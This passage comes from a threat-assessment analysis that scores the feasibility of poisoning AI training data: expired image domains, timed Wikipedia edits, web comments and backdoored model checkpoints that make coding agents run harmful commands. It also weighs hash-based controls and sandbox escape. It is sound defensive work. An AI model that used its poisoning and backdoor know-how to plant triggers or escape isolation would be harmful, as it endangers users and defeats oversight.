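- Elapsed time is up to a week (1 point), to find listed domains that have lapsed, buy some and put up replacement pictures.
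- Expertise is proficient (3), because the attacker has to choose captions and pictures that will change the label but doesn't need a new technique.
- Knowledge is public (0), because the index lists every address and caption.
- The window is easy (1). Planting is unlimited for someone who owns the domain, but the chosen picture has to stay on a forum for a few hours until the next scan.
- Equipment is standard (0), because an ordinary web server is enough.

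The total is 5, which means high feasibility. One small piece of evidence supports the unlimited planting window. Carlini and colleagues posted a notice on the domains they bought, offering to return any that had lapsed by accident, and nobody contacted them. However, their server returned errors instead of altered pictures, so visitors had less reason to complain.

The rating depends heavily on two of the five judgements:

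| Reading | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week's work, easy window | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High |
| Window rated difficult | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 | Medium |
| More than six months' wait counted as elapsed time | 19 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 | Low |
| Both changes | 19 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 32 | Very low |

All four rows describe the same attacker taking the same steps. For a major impact, the standard's example matrix converts these ratings into risk values from 4 down to 1, so one analyst would treat the attack as a priority and another would probably ignore it.

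Equipment matters less. Carlini and colleagues used 16 data-centre processors to train their test model. An attacker who wanted to run a similar test first would need specialised equipment, which adds 4 points. The first reading's score would rise to 9 and its feasibility would stay high, while the third's score would rise to 27 and its feasibility would drop from low to very low.

### Whether the wait should count

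The first reading is best justified for an attacker who will accept any model. Waiting takes this attacker almost no effort. They must renew the domain each year, but the server can otherwise run unattended. Controlling 0.01% of some datasets cost $60 a year or less.

Waiting doesn't necessarily lower the chance of success either, because each further year of the lease brings more downloads. The monthly chance may fall as people move to newer datasets, and the publisher may add hashes or withdraw the index. These are good reasons to record a lower chance of success, but they don't mean the attacker has done six months' work.

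For an attacker who wants one particular model, the second reading is right, because the attacker can't make up for a missed download. The total of 14 is only just medium, because an attacker who finished the work within a day would score 13, which rates as high.

The third and fourth readings are hard to defend because they count the attacker's waiting time as work. Nineteen points would be reasonable if the attacker had to work for more than six months, for instance by replacing deleted material every day.

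Other published versions of the scale would change the result again. Abouelnaga and Jakobs assign 10 points for up to six months, while Annex G assigns 17. If an analyst counted a five-month wait, the total would be 14 (medium feasibility) with Abouelnaga and Jakobs's values and 21 (low feasibility) with Annex G's.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on the cameras of autonomous vehicles, leaves out elapsed time because most of the attacks exploit hardware characteristics. It also redefines the window of opportunity as the distance from which researchers tested the attack. An attack from tens of metres away gets 0 points, while a remote attack and one from less than 10 centimetres both get 10. The survey keeps the usual rating bands even though it removes a factor worth up to 19 points. Without elapsed time, the expired domain would score 4 with an easy window and 13 with a difficult one,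 so all four readings in the table would be rated high.

### The other three paths

In the Wikipedia and comment attacks in the next table, the attacker wants a public chatbot to write gibberish after a trigger. This took 250 poisoned documents in experiments by Souly and colleagues. In the checkpoint attack, the attacker wants a coding agent to run harmful commands when it works on a particular software project. Triggering is unlimited in all three cases because anyone can type the trigger into the chatbot, and the agent's users supply the trigger by opening the project.

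| Factor | Wikipedia edits before a snapshot | Comments on public pages | Backdoored checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month (4): predict the copy times and make thousands of edits | Up to a month (4): find open comment sections and post thousands of comments | Up to a month (4): build and test a two-stage training process |
| Expertise | Proficient (3): fit a simple model to public edit histories | Proficient (3): automate a web browser | Expert (6): a few poisoned examples weren't enough for a reliable agent backdoor |
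| Knowledge | Public (0): Wikimedia publishes the schedule and edit histories | Public (0): the pages are open to everyone | Public (0): the original model is open |
| Window | Easy (1): each edit has to last an hour or two, and any snapshot will do | Moderate (4): comments have to last until a crawler visits | Unlimited (0): the upload can stay up until someone uses it |
| Equipment | Standard (0): an ordinary computer | Standard (0): free automation software | Specialised (4): a rented data-centre processor |
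| Total | 8: high | 11: high | 14: medium |

The elapsed times are rough estimates, because nobody has timed any of these attacks from start to finish. The Wikipedia estimate is the most favorable to the attacker. If a snapshot captures 6.5% of well-timed edits, 250 captured edits require about 3,850 attempts, and Wikipedia would block most people long before that. If getting around the blocks took more than a month of work, the total would rise to 21, which is a low feasibility rating. The "easy" window rating also assumes that an attacker can still predict when Wikimedia's new export copies a page, which nobody seems to have tested.

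The comment rating could also change if websites blocked repeated posts from one address. The attacker might then need hundreds of machines, which the Common Criteria guidance counts as specialised equipment, and that would bring the total to 15, or medium. If the comments had to last a month or more, the window would be difficult and the total would be 17, also medium.

Uploading a checkpoint takes no particular skill, but the path still gets an expertise rating of "expert" because training the checkpoint requires an expert. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) applies the same rule in its worked example, where one expert step gives the whole path that rating.

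Someone who copied AISLE's method of planting simpler backdoors with one small round of fine-tuning might need only a week (1) and proficient skill (3). With the rented processor, that gives 8 points, or high feasibility. Breier and Hou recommend rating hardware attacks for a follower who copies a known method, because vehicles can stay in service for more than a decade and methods spread in that time. Language models are usually in service for less time, but attackers can already read the research. For a company choosing a checkpoint today, 8 is probably the safer rating for a simple backdoor and 14 for one that reliably makes an agent take a complicated action.

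The totals oddly rank thousands of precisely timed Wikipedia edits as more feasible than a reliable checkpoint backdoor, even though the checkpoint's publisher controls the training and can test the result before release. The scale lowers feasibility for the skill and equipment the publisher needs but gives almost no weight to the likelihood that the Wikipedia edits fail.

### What the total leaves out

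The five factors measure what an attacker needs to attempt the attack. They don't include the chance that planted material gets into the training data, that it changes the model, or that the change survives later training.

ud din and Ahmed found a similar gap in their car study. Five attacks received the maximum risk value of 5. Every monitor they tested stayed silent for at least 97.6% of one attack, while at least one monitor raised the alarm for between 66% and 100% of each of the other four. They therefore added a term to one of the standard's example formulas:

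*risk = 1 + impact × feasibility × (1 − highest alarm rate)*

The hard-to-detect attack kept a risk of 4.91, and the other four fell to between 1.00 and 2.35.

This separates the attacks, but the new term is the share of individual measurements that the best monitor doesn't flag, not the chance that an attack goes unnoticed. One attack still has a risk of 2.35 because the monitor missed 34% of measurements. But the system took a measurement every thousandth of a second and the attack lasted 9.6 seconds, so the monitor raised more than 6,000 alarms. A driver or safety system is very unlikely to have missed them all. The formula also leaves out whether anything responds to an alarm in time to prevent harm.

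For training-time attacks, recording such measurements beside the rating is better than multiplying them into it. Many are missing, and the rest come from different models and measure different things, which a single product would hide. Each consideration should also count only once, as Breier and Hou advise for the factors they use. For example, an analyst who records a low chance of inclusion shouldn't also rate the window as difficult for the same reason.

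A record for the four paths might look like this:

| Path and rating | Chance that the material gets in | Evidence that it works | Evidence that it survives later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domain: 5, high | Nearly certain for a developer who downloads during the lease and checks no hashes; unknown for others | 6 of 10 pictures mislabelled, in one model | None |
| Wikipedia edits: 8, high | 6.5% per well-timed edit, before filtering | 250 documents produced gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish survived at a poison rate of 0.001%, but nobody tested as few as 250 documents |
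| Comments: 11, high | 4.0% per published comment | Unknown for texts as short as a comment | As for Wikipedia |
| Checkpoint: 14, medium | Depends on how many people use it, which nobody has measured | 84% to 95% of triggered tests with the stronger training mix | Survived a short round of reinforcement learning |

The 4.0% for comments combines the survival rates for text extraction and filtering from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The evidence for the checkpoint is slightly better than the table suggests, because Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors fine-tuned into models survived clean safety training.

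The company can fill some gaps with its own information. Suppose it thinks there is a 25% chance that its supplier downloaded the image dataset after an attacker had taken over the domains. With 6 of 10 pictures mislabelled, the chance that this attacker's picture gets the wrong label is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%. The 25% is a guess, but the supplier could settle the question by giving the download date. A company that has no basis for a guess should write "unknown", because a blank or a zero would look like evidence of safety.

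#### An example with a more ambitious goal

The record becomes more useful when the attacker's goal changes. Suppose the attacker wants the comments to make a command-line agent download and run the attacker's program. The factor levels might not change, so the path would still score 11 and rate as high.

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the smallest amount of poison that had any effect was about 2,500 documents, which produced a backdoor that worked in 0.07% of single attempts. At 4.0% per comment, the attacker would have to publish about 63,000 comments to match that amount. Matching the 500,000 documents used in the main experiments would take about 12.6 million comments. Both estimates favour the attacker, because the poisoned documents in the experiments were several times as long as a typical comment.

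A useful entry would therefore read: "11 points, high; about 63,000 published comments; 0.07% success per attempt; one training run." The number of runs matters because results varied widely between them. The entry should also define success. Hu and colleagues counted the commands the agent wrote but did not run them, though a language model judged that 93.7% of those produced by the rare trigger would have worked.

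Writing down the number of comments may also lead the analyst to correct the rating. If publishing 63,000 comments took between one and six months of real work, elapsed time would rise from 4 points to 17 and the total to 24, which is a low feasibility rating.

The rating should still determine the risk value, so that the company can compare poisoning with its other threats. The company can use the record to decide which high-rated paths to deal with first. In extreme cases, it can also use the record to justify overriding the total, since the Common Criteria guidance lets an evaluator cite reliance on unlikely events as a reason for a different rating. According to the table, a company that uses a listed image dataset should deal with expired domains before Wikipedia edits, although both rate as high.

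### What a control does to the rating

Whether content hashes stop the expired-domain attack depends on what the hashes cover, when the publisher computed them and whether the developer's software checks them.

| Situation | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hashes | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High |
| Hashes published, but the software ignores them | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High |
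| Software checks a perceptual hash | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Software checks a cryptographic hash from before the takeover | – | – | – | None | – | – | Path closed |

A cryptographic hash blocks this attack path because the attacker has no practical way to make a different picture with the same hash. More time or skill wouldn't help, so the path doesn't need a feasibility score.

A perceptual hash, like those supplied with COYO-700M, raises the score but doesn't rule out the attack, because an attacker can still craft a harmful image that matches the hash. The score in the table is based on an expert needing up to a month and specialised equipment to do this. If somebody published an easy tool for fooling perceptual hashes, the total could fall back to 5.

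Hashes published with a dataset don't always protect it against swapped pictures. Carlini and colleagues found that LAION-5B had been released with hashes of each web address and caption. Those hashes can show that nobody has changed the list, but they don't protect against a new picture at an old address. A hash of the picture itself is worse than no hash if it was computed after the attacker bought the domain, because the attacker's picture will then pass the check as the original.

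If a developer turned off the right check to recover the many harmless pictures it rejects, the path would return to 5 points.

The company therefore needs evidence before it lowers the feasibility rating. In an example by Breier and Hou, an attack on a car's security chip scores 8 points (high feasibility) when the supplier has provided no test results. Once the supplier provides a summary of tests that cover the chip as the car uses it, the attack scores 27 (very low feasibility). For a listed dataset, suitable evidence might be a download log that shows rejected pictures, together with the date the publisher computed the hashes.

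Some controls reduce the attacker's success without changing the rating. If a developer had a language model rewrite every web page, an attacker would have to publish about 530,000 comments instead of 6,300 to get 250 copies of the gibberish backdoor into the data. The total would stay at 11 unless the extra work took more than a month, which would raise it to 24 and make the feasibility rating low. The record beside the rating would show the improvement either way.

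Success rates before and after a control are comparable only if they are calculated in the same way. Copying Wikipedia's articles in random order would leave an estimated 10.5% of them exposed, compared with an estimated 6.5% without the defence. The figure is higher because the 6.5% is a cautious minimum while the 10.5% comes from an average reversion time, not because random order would make the attack easier.

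Controls on the finished product work differently because they can add a step to the attack path. If a coding agent runs in an isolated environment, a backdoored checkpoint can still try to run its command, but the attacker also needs a way out of the environment. The analyst should add this escape to the path and raise any factor for which it is the hardest step. For example, if the escape required multiple experts, the checkpoint's total would rise from 14 to 16, but its rating would stay medium. Isolation would close the path only for harms that the agent cannot cause from inside the environment.

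A company can decide in advance how much improvement it needs. According to Breier and Hou, a companion specification called ISO/SAE PAS 8475 introduces a targeted attack feasibility, which is the feasibility that should remain after controls. If the target for the expired-domain path were "low or below", an enforced cryptographic hash would meet it, but a perceptual hash, at 15 points, would not.

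Closing one attack path may not lower a threat's rating, because the rating then depends on the easiest path that remains. In another of Breier and Hou's examples, an attacker can read a secret key through an open debugging port, an attack that scores 3 points. Locking the port leaves an attack on the chip's power supply that scores 8, so the threat is still rated high. Breier and Hou remove the threat by redesigning the system so that the car no longer contains the shared secret.

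The image company has the same problem. Even after it starts checking hashes, an attacker can publish new pictures and captions on a website and hope that the next dataset includes them. The publisher would compute its hashes from the attacker's pictures, so they would pass the check. This path could also score 5 points, so the threat would stay high, but the chance of inclusion would fall from nearly certain to unknown. To close this path too, the company would have to stop training on pictures that strangers can supply.
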